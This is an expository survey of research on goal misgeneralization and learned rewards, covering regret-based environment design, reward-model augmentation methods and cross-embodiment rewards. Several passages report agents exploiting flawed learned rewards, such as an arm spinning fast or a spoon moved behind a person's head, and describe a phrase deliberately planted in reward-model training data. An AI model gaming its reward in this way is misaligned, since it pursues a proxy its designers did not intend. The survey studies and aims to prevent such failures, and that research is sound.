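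### Why rare counterexamples may not be enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent can do almost perfectly in training while pursuing a proxy goal, if distinguishing levels are rare enough. They describe the change from training to deployment with three numbers:

- **α** is the share of training levels that are distinguishing.
- **β** is the corresponding share in deployment, which is larger than α.
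- **C** measures how much the proxy can cost. In each distinguishing level, at least one policy that pursues the proxy optimally falls more than C short of the best possible return.

They assume that all the other levels are non-distinguishing and that returns lie between 0 and 1.

Domain randomization trains a policy to maximize average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Training time and data are limited, so suppose the policy's average return is only within ε of the best possible. The first theorem shows that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy within that margin is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return there.

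To prove this, the researchers construct a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, because every optimal way of pursuing the proxy there is also optimal for the intended goal. It loses at most 1 in distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the allowed ε.

For example, suppose a robot always brings the ceramic object, and this costs 0.8 in each distinguishing kitchen. If 1% of the training kitchens are distinguishing, its average return is

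0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008

below the best possible. If training stops within 0.01 of the best, this robot is an acceptable result. If every kitchen in deployment is distinguishing, it loses 0.8 on average, which is 100 times as much. If only half are, it loses 0.4.

If 10% of the training kitchens were distinguishing, the robot would lose 0.08 on average, so its policy could not be within 0.01 of the best. If 0.1% were, it would lose only 0.0008. The total number of kitchens doesn't affect these averages. A million kitchens with 1% distinguishing contain 10,000 counterexamples, but learning from them would still improve the average by only 0.008.

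Friedl and colleagues showed that training can produce the wrong policy when it never separates the two goals. The theorem shows that this can also happen when training separates them occasionally. Neither result shows that training will produce the wrong policy.

### Looking for levels where the agent does badly

If distinguishing levels are too rare, a designer can show them to the agent more often. *Regret* offers a way to find them without knowing what the proxy is. It is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets there. With ξ standing for a level, in the same way that it stood for the simulator's settings earlier, the regret of a policy π is

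G(π, ξ) = V*_ξ(s₁) − V^π_ξ(s₁).

This has the same form as the sim-to-real gap, but the level can be any that the simulator is able to produce. Minimax regret training looks for a policy whose regret is as small as possible in the level where it is largest:

π_MR = argmin_π max_ξ G(π, ξ).

The robot that always brings ceramic objects has zero regret in ordinary kitchens and a regret of 0.8 in distinguishing ones, so its largest regret is 0.8 even if only one kitchen in a million is distinguishing.

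In their second theorem, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best return in deployment, for any mix of levels from the same set. A policy's average regret in deployment can't exceed its regret in its worst level. If the policy can tell which level it is in, it can in principle act optimally in all of them, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that optimum therefore loses at most 0.01 in deployment, which rules out the robot that loses 0.8.

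The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't tell levels apart. Suppose two kitchens look identical, but one owner wants the glass mug and the other wants the ceramic one, and choosing the wrong mug lowers the reward by 1. The robot's best worst-case strategy is to choose at random, which gives an expected regret of 0.5 in each kitchen. Minimax regret then gives the robot no incentive to reduce its regret below 0.5 in any other kitchen, even one where it could act perfectly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that refining the objective could address this.

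Training on the levels where the agent's return is lowest, rather than where its regret is highest, fails when some levels are impossible. Suppose the cheese is ten steps away in one maze and behind solid walls in another, and the mouse fails to reach it in both. Its return is 0 in both. But at a discount factor of 0.999, the best possible return is about 0.99 in the first maze and 0 in the second, so only the first has high regret. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected mazes by low return, about 80% of the stored mazes in most settings were unsolvable, and the mice didn't learn to do well even in ordinary mazes.

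### How the methods did in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested domain randomization against two methods of regret-based unsupervised environment design, in which an algorithm called the adversary keeps changing the distribution of training levels in search of high regret. In *robust prioritized level replay*, the adversary generates levels from the original distribution, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on stored levels, and the adversary updates the estimates as the agent improves. *ACCEL* also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps edited versions with high estimated regret.

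The researchers built simplified versions of Langosco and colleagues' games. The agent is again a mouse in a maze, but it receives a grid of object positions instead of a picture. For each method, they varied the share of distinguishing levels in the original distribution from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They then tested the mouse on distinguishing levels.

| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels needed by domain randomization |
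|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, mice trained with domain randomization did well on ordinary levels and poorly on distinguishing ones. In the two cheese worlds, the researchers checked that the mice were still competent by measuring how often they reached the corner or the dish. In Keys and Chests, they counted the keys each mouse carried. These measures of the proxy rose as the return for the intended goal fell, as one would expect from goal misgeneralization.

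The regret-based methods usually worked with fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with a smaller share. The adversaries selected distinguishing levels far more often than the original distribution produced them, as the theory predicts.

The results depended on how well the adversary estimated regret. Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible return in each level, which a program could find in these small worlds by searching the maze. With exact values, ACCEL did well in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, including one in 100,000.

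In more complex environments, a designer usually can't calculate the best possible return, so the researchers also tested estimating regret from the highest return the agent had ever obtained in the level. If the agent has never done well there, the estimate is low even when the true regret is high. This caused ACCEL to fail in Keys and Chests, where it did worse than ordinary domain randomization. The distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent was unlikely to open them quickly by luck and reveal what return was possible. ACCEL's level editing worsened the problem by leading the adversary further towards levels that only appeared to have high regret.

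Even with a successful method, some of the trained mice could still fail at certain cheese positions while doing well elsewhere, as maps of their performance showed. The regret-based methods also took about twice as long to run as domain randomization, because they had to try out levels before deciding which to use. In the two cheese worlds, a run took about 80 minutes instead of 40.

In Cheese on a Dish, with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents trained with domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With fewer distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The improvement from longer training fits the first theorem, since more training should bring the policy closer to the best possible average and so reduce ε.

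### Is 2% enough?

The theorem gives no universal threshold, so it is compatible with both the 10% thresholds and Langosco and colleagues' finding that moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels made a large difference. How close training gets to the best policy depends on the game, the algorithm and the length of training, and so does the share of distinguishing levels needed. Langosco and colleagues didn't test any share between 0% and 2%, so CoinRun might also have a threshold below which moving the coin hardly helps.

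How the agent receives information also affects the threshold. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues listed the dish's position six times in the mouse's input and the cheese's once, to make the dish easier to learn about. With each position listed once, all the methods were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding more copies of the dish's position made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

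The 1% figure for Cheese on a Dish therefore depends on a design choice as well as the task. A camera image can also favour one feature over another, as when shrinking the picture hid the line more often than the gem. A designer can't apply a threshold from one of these games to a kitchen robot. It is safer to raise the share of distinguishing kitchens and test whether the robot still brings the wrong object.

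### Does the designer have to foresee the problem?

Langosco and colleagues had to suspect that the coin's position mattered before they would think to move it. Shah and colleagues recommend more diverse training, but point out that designers would need to anticipate all the relevant kinds of diversity before deployment. People often miss misleading correlations even in image classification. Shah and colleagues cite a system for classifying skin lesions that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler.

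The feature that needs to vary may not be visible in any single image. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained in 25-step episodes, where monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training in 100-step episodes fixed the problem because the agent experienced periods without monsters. Randomizing the colours of the apples, shields and monsters would not have exposed it to such periods.

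Other features stay fixed because the world has not changed yet. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to schedule a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She always meets her friends in restaurants, so the assistant would behave the same way whether its goal was to book restaurants or to arrange what she prefers. To separate the two goals, a designer would have had to think of a reason for her to stop going out.

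Adversarial level design partly answers this objection, because nobody has to tell the adversary what the proxy is. If a robot has learned to fetch ceramic objects when its owner wants mugs, it will bring vases in kitchens with glass mugs and ceramic vases, and its regret there will be high. The adversary can find those kitchens by measuring regret.

However, the simulator has to be able to produce such a kitchen. If it contains no glass mugs or ceramic vases, the adversary will never find a kitchen that separates the two goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the same limit in their experiments. In the main version of ACCEL, edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so the method had no distinguishing levels to work with if the original distribution contained none. When edits could move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL succeeded even with that original distribution.

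The designer thus no longer has to identify the proxy, but still has to build a simulator in which the proxy can fail. This is easier when the designer can vary many things without knowing which will matter. Randomization offers less protection against a change like the pandemic, which a simulator of restaurant bookings probably wouldn't include.

The reward also has to be correct in the unusual levels that the adversary finds. In the grid worlds, the program could always check whether the mouse had reached the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these rare cases, and suggest that future methods treat the goal as uncertain in them. If a learned reward recognized mugs only by their ceramic surface, the adversary would measure no regret in the kitchen where the robot brings the vase.

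## Does augmentation make learned rewards more reliable?

A robot that learns its reward from people's judgements can learn the wrong reward, and then even a perfectly trained policy will bring the wrong object. Researchers have tried to improve learned rewards by augmenting clips of behaviour, images of experts at work and answers written by language models. Augmentation can clearly reduce the number of judgements people have to give. There is less evidence that it makes a reward rank behaviour correctly in situations nobody has judged, and most of that evidence comes from language models.

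### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose the owner watches two short clips of the robot, A and B, and says which is better. A network called the reward model gives each step a score, and r(A) is the sum of the scores in clip A. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the two sums into the probability that the owner chooses A:

P(A ≻ B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

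where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Training adjusts the network to reduce the preference loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.31 if the owner chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. If the chosen clip's lead grows from 1 to 3, the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.05.

The loss depends only on the size of the gap, not on whether the mug or the kitchen light caused it. If most of the clips the owner liked show a sunny kitchen, the model can lower its loss by giving sunshine a positive score. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from language models, where a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting words if 80% of the winning answers are the longer ones. It also shows that when a nuisance feature and real quality are perfectly correlated, no amount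 of such data can reveal which one people were responding to. The all-ceramic mugs posed the same problem, but here it affects the reward as well as the policy.

### Accurate on comparisons, wrong when optimized

Causal confusion means relying on a feature that merely accompanies the one that matters. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied it in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target. In the second task, a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and in the third, a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm.

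Each task already had a reward function, which the researchers treated as the true reward. They trained an expert on it and mixed random actions into the expert's behaviour to get 324 runs of varying quality. They then used the true reward to label the better run in each of the 52,326 possible pairs, and trained a reward model on those labels. A new agent trained for a million steps on the learned reward alone. The table compares its results with those of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over three seeds.

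| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Learned return of the agent trained on the learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned return of the agent trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| Success of the agent trained on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success of the agent trained on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |

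The learned reward gave the worse agent the higher score in every task, so the failures come from agents finding behaviour that the reward overrated, not from poor reinforcement learning.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun far faster than in any of the training runs, where speed had a slight positive correlation with reward. In Feeding, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the training runs, and the reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

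Removing features that didn't affect the true reward, such as joint speed, improved performance on Reacher a great deal. It didn't help on Feeding, where the reward model had misused a feature that does matter. Hiding the food from the reward model lowered success on Feeding to 4%, although an agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food either.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons predicted agent performance poorly throughout. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse agents than others with 98.5%. When Tien and colleagues added errors to the labels in Feeding, the learned reward was closer to the true one on the original runs but further from it on the states agents reached during reinforcement learning. A penalty for straying from the original runs made performance worse. In a preliminary test, they collected new comparisons from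 the latest agent over 50 rounds, and the problem remained.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, a 2024 follow-up, calls the problem reward confusion and links it to goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, whereas the spinning arm did what its reward favoured, and the mistake was in the reward itself.

Tien and colleagues didn't test augmentation. In Reacher, randomizing the recorded speeds while keeping the labels might have helped, since the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force the arm uses. In Feeding, the designer would have had to realize that the spoon needed to appear behind the head as well as in front.

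### Fewer comparisons for the same result

In *SURF*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) described their method as the first data augmentation designed specifically for learning rewards. Given two 60-step clips and the teacher's choice between them, the program shortens both clips. It picks a length between 45 and 55 steps, keeps a random stretch of that length from each clip and reuses the original label. The stretches are equally long because the reward model compares the sums of their scores. This method assumes that a person who prefers one clip would still prefer it with a few steps missing.

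SURF also labels pairs that nobody has judged. The reward model predicts which of the two a person would prefer, and SURF adds the pair to the training data if the predicted probability exceeds a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task.

On Window Open, a simulated robot arm task, SURF needed 400 comparisons to match an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE, the method it builds on, needed 2,500. On Walker Walk with 100 comparisons, cropping and the invented labels each helped, and combining them helped most. Adding random noise to the states hurt performance. SURF also helped agents that learn from images, where 200 comparisons were enough to match an agent trained on the true reward on Walker Walk.

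These agents optimized a learned reward and succeeded by the true one, so SURF avoided any failure as bad as the spinning arm on these tasks. But the teacher, a program that applied the true reward without error, kept comparing fresh clips while the agent trained, and the tests took place in the same surroundings as the training. Park and colleagues therefore show that augmentation reduces the number of labels needed, though a reward model can also learn the same wrong reward from fewer labels. They don't show that the finished reward would rank behaviour correctly in a different kitchen, which is the property that protects against misgeneralization.

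The invented labels could even make such an answer harder to correct. The threshold removes only low-confidence pairs, so a model that scores ceramic objects above glass ones with high confidence will label new pairs the same way and then train on those labels.

Cropping can also mislabel clips by removing the event that determined the label. If the robot drops the mug in the last step of a clip, only about one crop in ten includes the drop, but the other nine keep the same label. Cropping is safer for walking, because one stretch of a walk looks much like another.

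### Altered images for a discriminator

Imitation learning can produce a reward without comparisons. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a network called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's. The agent earns reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's.

A discriminator that compares images may tell the expert from the agent by a detail unrelated to the task. If the expert worked in the morning and the agent practises in the evening, the discriminator can separate their images by brightness alone, and the agent earns little reward however well it handles the mug. Augmentation randomly changes the brightness of both sets of images but keeps the labels "expert" and "agent", so brightness becomes a less reliable clue.

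*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) varied brightness, contrast and saturation, cropped and rotated the images, and added noise. In its experiments, augmentation was necessary to stop the discriminator from overfitting. Augmentation was essential on a version of a lifting task called "lift distracted", but on the ordinary version the paper's method, TRAIL, did equally well without it. Later methods for learning from video also alter the images, with random crops in *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information* (2023) and colour and brightness changes in *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (2024). Videos of people pose a further problem, because colour changes can't make a human hand look like a gripper.

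The discriminator keeps changing as the agent improves. A good final agent shows that the reward was useful during training, but not that the final discriminator would rank behaviour correctly in a new environment.

Altering an expert's actions is riskier than altering the images. *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Trajectorial Augmentation and Correction* (2021) points out that a little noise in the actions can easily turn a success into a failure, and that such augmentation is legitimate only if the label is guaranteed to still hold. Its method therefore corrects the distorted runs and keeps only the successful ones. This filtering requires a way to recognize success, which designers who learn a reward from people often lack.

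### Swapped and rewritten answers

Chatbot developers use the same preference loss to fit reward models to people's choices between two answers to a prompt. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. These reward models often favour long answers, bold type or stock phrases.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues' method, RRM (robust reward model), leaves the text alone and swaps answers between prompts. Suppose one prompt asks how to descale a kettle and another asks for a poem. The program adds two kinds of pairs:

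- An answer about kettles competes with a poem under the kettle prompt, and the answer about kettles wins, even if it was the rejected one in its original pair.
- Two answers to other prompts compete under the kettle prompt, and the result is a tie.

After augmentation, a long answer in bold type that won under its own prompt loses or ties under others, so length and bold type predict the winner less well. The chosen answer was the longer one in about 60% of pairs before augmentation, and lengths were more balanced afterwards.

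The researchers discarded added pairs that an ordinary reward model already handled well, then trained on 2.4 million pairs instead of the original 700,000. Average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. Accuracy on hard chat questions rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

The drop in reasoning may be related to what RRM counts as irrelevant. It treats everything that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artefact, yet a false statement or an insult is a fault under any prompt. When an insulting answer and a polite one both appear under the wrong prompt, RRM labels them a tie. Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation, that artefacts matter less in mathematics and coding. Their experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

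Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, change the label when they change the content. In their method, CROME, a language model lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer so that one of those qualities gets worse or better. The original beats the worse version and loses to the better one. CROME also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them ties, with the loss

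−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. This is smallest when Δ is zero.

The table shows the percent accuracy on RewardBench of three pairwise models, which compare two answers directly. Srivastava and colleagues trained all three from the same 9-billion-parameter language model on the same set of human-style preferences.

| | Ordinary reward model | RRM | CROME |
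|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Hard chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |

This time RRM lost no accuracy on reasoning, but it lost some on safety. CROME improved on both, even though it also uses ties. Its degraded answers may teach the model which differences matter, making up for any useful distinctions the model loses from training on ties. When Srivastava and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry form of the model, however, CROME scored 65.8% on hard chat and RRM scored 69.2%.

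They also tested whether the models kept their rankings when answers changed in ways that preserve the meaning, such as paraphrases or irrelevant comments in code. CROME beat the earlier models on 21 of 23 such changes without having trained on them. Part of that lead came from its higher starting accuracy. On the changed answers, CROME lost 19.8% of its RewardBench accuracy and RRM lost 21.5%.

Srivastava and colleagues considered labelling an answer and its paraphrase a tie, which is the closest equivalent to recolouring an image. They warn that a rewrite may accidentally change the content. In their tests, labelling two answers a tie when both were paired with an unrelated question gave the best results on RewardBench, while another kind of rewrite did best on the changed answers.

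*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) strips the chosen answer of surface features such as formatting, then measures how much the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores changes, without labeling the altered answer. If the gap falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the original pair gets a weight of only 0.3 in the next update, because the model seems to be relying on surface features. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where style and substance favor different answers, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The pair weights need to be recomputed during training, since computing them only once beforehand lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 38.5%.

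The DynaCF paper acknowledges that its edits may sometimes remove useful information. When that happens, the method gives too little weight to a good comparison, but it doesn't teach the model a false one.

### What happens under stronger optimization

A reward model can do well on a fixed list of answers and still fail once a chatbot trains against it, as the spinning arm did. Best-of-N selection is one way to optimize against a reward model. A language model writes N answers, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. As N grows, the selected answer is more likely to be one that the reward model overrates.

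Liu and colleagues measured how often the selected answer beat one from GPT-4, correcting for length. With an ordinary reward model, the win rate rose from 36.9% to 40.5% as N went from 8 to 64. With RRM, it rose from 47.7% to 62.8%, and the answers were about 40% shorter. They also deliberately introduced a flaw by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers in training. Fewer of the answers selected with RRM began with this phrase than of those selected with the ordinary model.

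RRM also helped when the language model was trained on the reward model's rankings, raising the corrected win rate from 33.5% to 52.5%. The ties contributed little to this gain, since training without them gave 51.7% and slightly better scores on a second benchmark.

With GPT-4 as the judge, CROME's selections beat RRM's about twice as often as they lost at every N from 4 to 32. On a set of harmful requests, selection with CROME let fewer harmful answers through than selection with RRM, and the gap widened as N grew. These are the best results for augmentation in this area because they show the reward holding up under a search that can exploit its weak points. But choosing among 32 or 64 answers is a mild search compared with a long run of reinforcement learning.

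Some later papers use remedies other than swapping or rewriting answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that training on adversarial examples makes reward models harder to exploit, and also finds RRM's swaps effective. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates relevant from irrelevant information inside the network. In one of its tests, a planted opening phrase lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points on familiar kinds of questions and 5.8 points on unfamiliar ones. The proposed model's accuracy fell much less.

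Removing one bias can also push a chatbot towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter but overconfident, and accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions but not on multiple-choice questions. Confidence and accuracy did not change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty was responsible.

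This experiment used a penalty rather than augmentation, but its proof covers any change that makes a reward depend less on one unwanted feature. No score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful fix from one that shifts the problem to another feature or overcorrects, even if the scorer knows the true reward. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published fixes and found none that reported enough evidence to distinguish these outcomes. They recommend optimizing at least two language models against the repaired reward and checking the answers for correctness, length, confidence and flattery. By that standard, the gains on RewardBench and RM-Bench are weak evidence. RRM's best-of-64 result is stronger, although length was the main side effect its developers tracked.

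### How a kept label teaches indifference

Augmentation can also cause the kind of error it is meant to prevent. If the program changes a feature of a clip that the person cared about but keeps the old label, the reward model learns to ignore that feature.

Suppose the owner wants the red mug and compares two clips that differ only in which mug the robot brings, red in clip A and blue in clip B. The owner chooses A. If the reward model gives a score of w to a mug that looks red and 0 to one that looks blue, the loss on this comparison is −log σ(w). Training raises w because the loss falls as w grows, from 0.69 at w = 0 to 0.13 at w = 2.

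Now the program makes a copy with the two hues swapped and keeps the label. Clip A shows a blue mug and still wins. The loss on the copy is −log σ(−w), which is 2.13 at w = 2. If half of the training examples are swapped copies, the average loss is

−½[log σ(w) + log σ(−w)].

The loss is 1.13 at w = 2, 0.81 at w = 1 and 0.69, its minimum, at w = 0. CROME uses the same formula for ties, so the program has in effect recorded that the owner had no preference, even though the owner said red was better.

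If only a quarter of the examples are swapped, the loss is smallest at w ≈ 1.1, where σ(w) = 0.75. The red mug therefore keeps a small advantage, as it did with a critic that also trained on ordinary images. Without any swapped copies, w would keep growing until some other part of training limited it.

Converting the clips to grayscale causes a different problem. The two mugs now look the same, so training on the grayscale copy doesn't change w. But if the robot also happened to move more slowly in clip A, slowness is the only visible difference left between the clips, and the model can reduce its loss on the copy only by rewarding slowness. Keeping the original label therefore shifts credit from a feature the owner cared about to one the owner may not have noticed.

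Keeping the label can also be the right choice. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) cites evidence that reward models change their preferences when the sentence "I am a woman." precedes otherwise identical answers. Training on both versions with the same label would be a reasonable remedy. But the paper notes that invariance isn't always desirable, because some tasks require treating groups differently.

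### Why the policy gives no warning

If the reward model scores any delivered mug at 1, a policy trained on it will bring whichever mug is nearer. The robot's measured return will be 1, the maximum, on every attempt, so the training curve will look like a complete success. But if the owner wants the red mug and it is nearer half the time, the robot will bring the right mug on only half of its attempts.

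Under a correct reward, a policy that wrongly ignored colour would lose return, and the designer could notice. When a learned reward is faulty, the designer measures success with the same reward that caused the failure. Tien and colleagues' spinning arm had a learned return of 45.0, while the agent that usually touched the target scored 3.4. A designer without access to the true reward would have had no reason to prefer the second agent.

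The reward model's overall accuracy can hide the damage, just as an agent's average return can. If colour decides 5% of the comparisons, a model that ignores it still gets about half of those right by chance, so its accuracy falls by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

Asking the owner to compare clips of the robot's latest behaviour can expose the mistake, since the owner will object to the blue mug. But the new comparisons won't correct the reward if the program recolours those clips too and keeps their labels. A designer who suspects the problem can set aside unaltered comparisons in which only colour differs and test the reward model on them. An accuracy near 50% would mean the model ignores colour.

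## Can rewards learned from human videos ignore the body and the camera?

A person can show a robot a task, such as putting a glass on a shelf, by filming themselves doing it. The robot can't copy the movements directly because its arm has different joints, and its camera usually views the kitchen from another angle. The robot needs a learned reward that scores what happened to the glass, regardless of whose hand moved it or where the camera stood. Embodiment (the body that performs the task) and viewpoint should therefore be nuisance features for this reward.

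The policy, by contrast, has to take the body into account. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens in a cup. A person would probably scoop them all up at once, while a two-fingered gripper might need to move them one by one. Both should receive full reward, but they need different movements to earn it.

Most of the methods below train an encoder to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images showing the same stage of a task get similar embeddings. They differ mainly in how they select which images should get similar embeddings.

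### Matching two cameras

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, had two people film the same action with synchronized phones. Their method, TCN, trains on three frames at a time. The anchor a comes from one camera, the positive p shows the same moment from the other camera, and the negative n comes from the anchor's camera at a different time. The anchor has to be closer to the positive than to the negative by some margin m. *Multi-View Masked World Models for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023) writes this as a loss:

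max(‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + m, 0),

where f(x) is the embedding of frame x. Suppose the margin is 0.2, and the squared distances are 0.3 to the positive and 0.4 to the negative. The loss is then 0.1, and it falls to zero once the negative is at least 0.5 away.

The anchor and the positive show the same event but look different, so the encoder learns to ignore the camera angle, lighting and background. Because the negative looks like the anchor, the encoder must also encode what changed between them, such as the tilt of a cup.

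The loss trains invariance to the camera but not to the body, because both frames in a matching pair show the same hand. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that similar actions by different bodies still have similar embeddings because the actions share some function and appearance.

To reward a robot, TCN compares the embedding w of its camera image at step t with the embedding v of the human video at the same step:

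R = −α‖w − v‖² − β√(c + ‖w − v‖²),

where α and β are weights and c is a small constant. The squared term matters most when the embeddings are far apart. The square root still gives a clear signal when they are close, which helps the robot refine its movements.

The main test was pouring. The encoder trained on about 20 minutes of people pouring, 20 minutes of people handling cups and bottles in other ways, and 20 minutes of robot arms with cups. A real robot arm then practised pouring beads, with its reward based on a single video of a person pouring liquid. After ten rounds of ten attempts, it consistently succeeded. It failed when the reward used embeddings from a standard image classifier, or from either of two encoders trained on the same footage without matching the cameras' views.

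The encoder had already seen the robot's own arm, and Sermanet and colleagues found that clips of robot arms were important. They tested new camera angles in a different experiment, in which a robot copied a person's pose. The error in the robot's joint angles rose when the camera was placed between its training positions, but stayed below that of a model trained on human labels alone. This suggests some robustness to changes in camera angle, though the experiment didn't test the reward.

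The embedding also lost some information that matters for pouring. To test the embedding, the researchers matched each frame of one video to its nearest neighbour in another and compared human labels for the two frames. The labels for whether the hand was touching the container differed in 7.8% of cases, while the labels for whether the receiving cup held liquid differed in 31.5%. Random matching gave errors of about 50% on both.

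### Matching stages of a task across bodies

TCN's reward expects the robot to keep pace with the person in the video. A robot that pours correctly but at half the speed will be compared with the wrong frames. XIRL (cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning) removes this requirement by finding the matching frames itself. It uses a loss called temporal cycle-consistency, which trains the encoder as follows:

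1. Take frame t of one video, such as the moment a hand lifts a glass, with embedding u_t.
2. Look for its match in a second video, perhaps one of a gripper. The match v̂ is an average of that video's frame embeddings v_k, with weights proportional to exp(−‖u_t − v_k‖²), so the closest frames count most.
3. Go back to the first video and give each frame k a probability β_k proportional to exp(−‖v̂ − u_k‖²).
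4. Compute the expected frame number μ = Σ β_k k, and adjust the encoder to reduce (μ − t)².

If the cycle starts at frame 10 and returns to frame 12 on average, the loss is 4. If the encoder gave every frame the same embedding, the cycle would always return to the middle of the video on average, so the loss would be high for most frames. To keep the loss low, the encoder has to track something that changes during the task and looks recognizably similar in both videos. This training doesn't require labels for the frames, actions or bodies.

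The encoder may match frames using something other than the task. If a kitchen timer started at zero in every video, the encoder could match frames by the time shown. The timer would be a proxy for progress, just as ceramic was a proxy for mugs.

XIRL then computes a goal embedding g, the average embedding of the last frames of all the videos. The reward in state s is

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ,

where φ(s) is the embedding of the current image. The scale κ keeps the rewards in a convenient range, and Zakka and colleagues set it to the average distance between a video's first frame and the goal.

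Suppose each embedding has two numbers. A video of a hand ends at (4, 1) and a video of kitchen tongs ends at (4, −1), so g = (4, 0). Both start at (0, 0), which is 4 from the goal, so κ = 4. A gripper that appeared in neither video then gets these rewards:

| Embedding of the current image | Squared distance to the goal | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 16 | −4 |
| (1, 0) | 9 | −2.25 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | −1 |
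| (3, 0) | 1 | −0.25 |
| (4, 0) | 0 | 0 |

If the gripper advances one unit per step, its rewards on the way to the goal add up to −2.25 − 1 − 0.25 + 0 = −3.5. If it advances two units per step, they add up to −1, and it then gets 0 for each step it stays at the goal. XIRL therefore rewards speed, even if everyone in the videos moved slowly.

Zakka and colleagues tested XIRL on a simulated sweeping task, in which an agent seen from above pushes three blocks into a target zone. They used four bodies: a short, a medium and a long stick, and a round gripper with two arms. The long stick could sweep all the blocks at once and took 48 steps on average, while the gripper took 111. For each body, they learned a reward from videos of the other three and then used it to train that body.

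XIRL's rewards worked significantly better on the new bodies than those from single-camera TCN, a classifier of final frames, and an earlier method that assumed all bodies work at the same pace. Agents learned from XIRL's rewards at least as quickly as from the true reward, which counts only blocks already in the zone and so gives no credit for progress towards it. This is good evidence that a reward can carry over to a new body, at least in a simple two-dimensional world. The camera never moved, so the experiment doesn't show whether XIRL can ignore the viewpoint.

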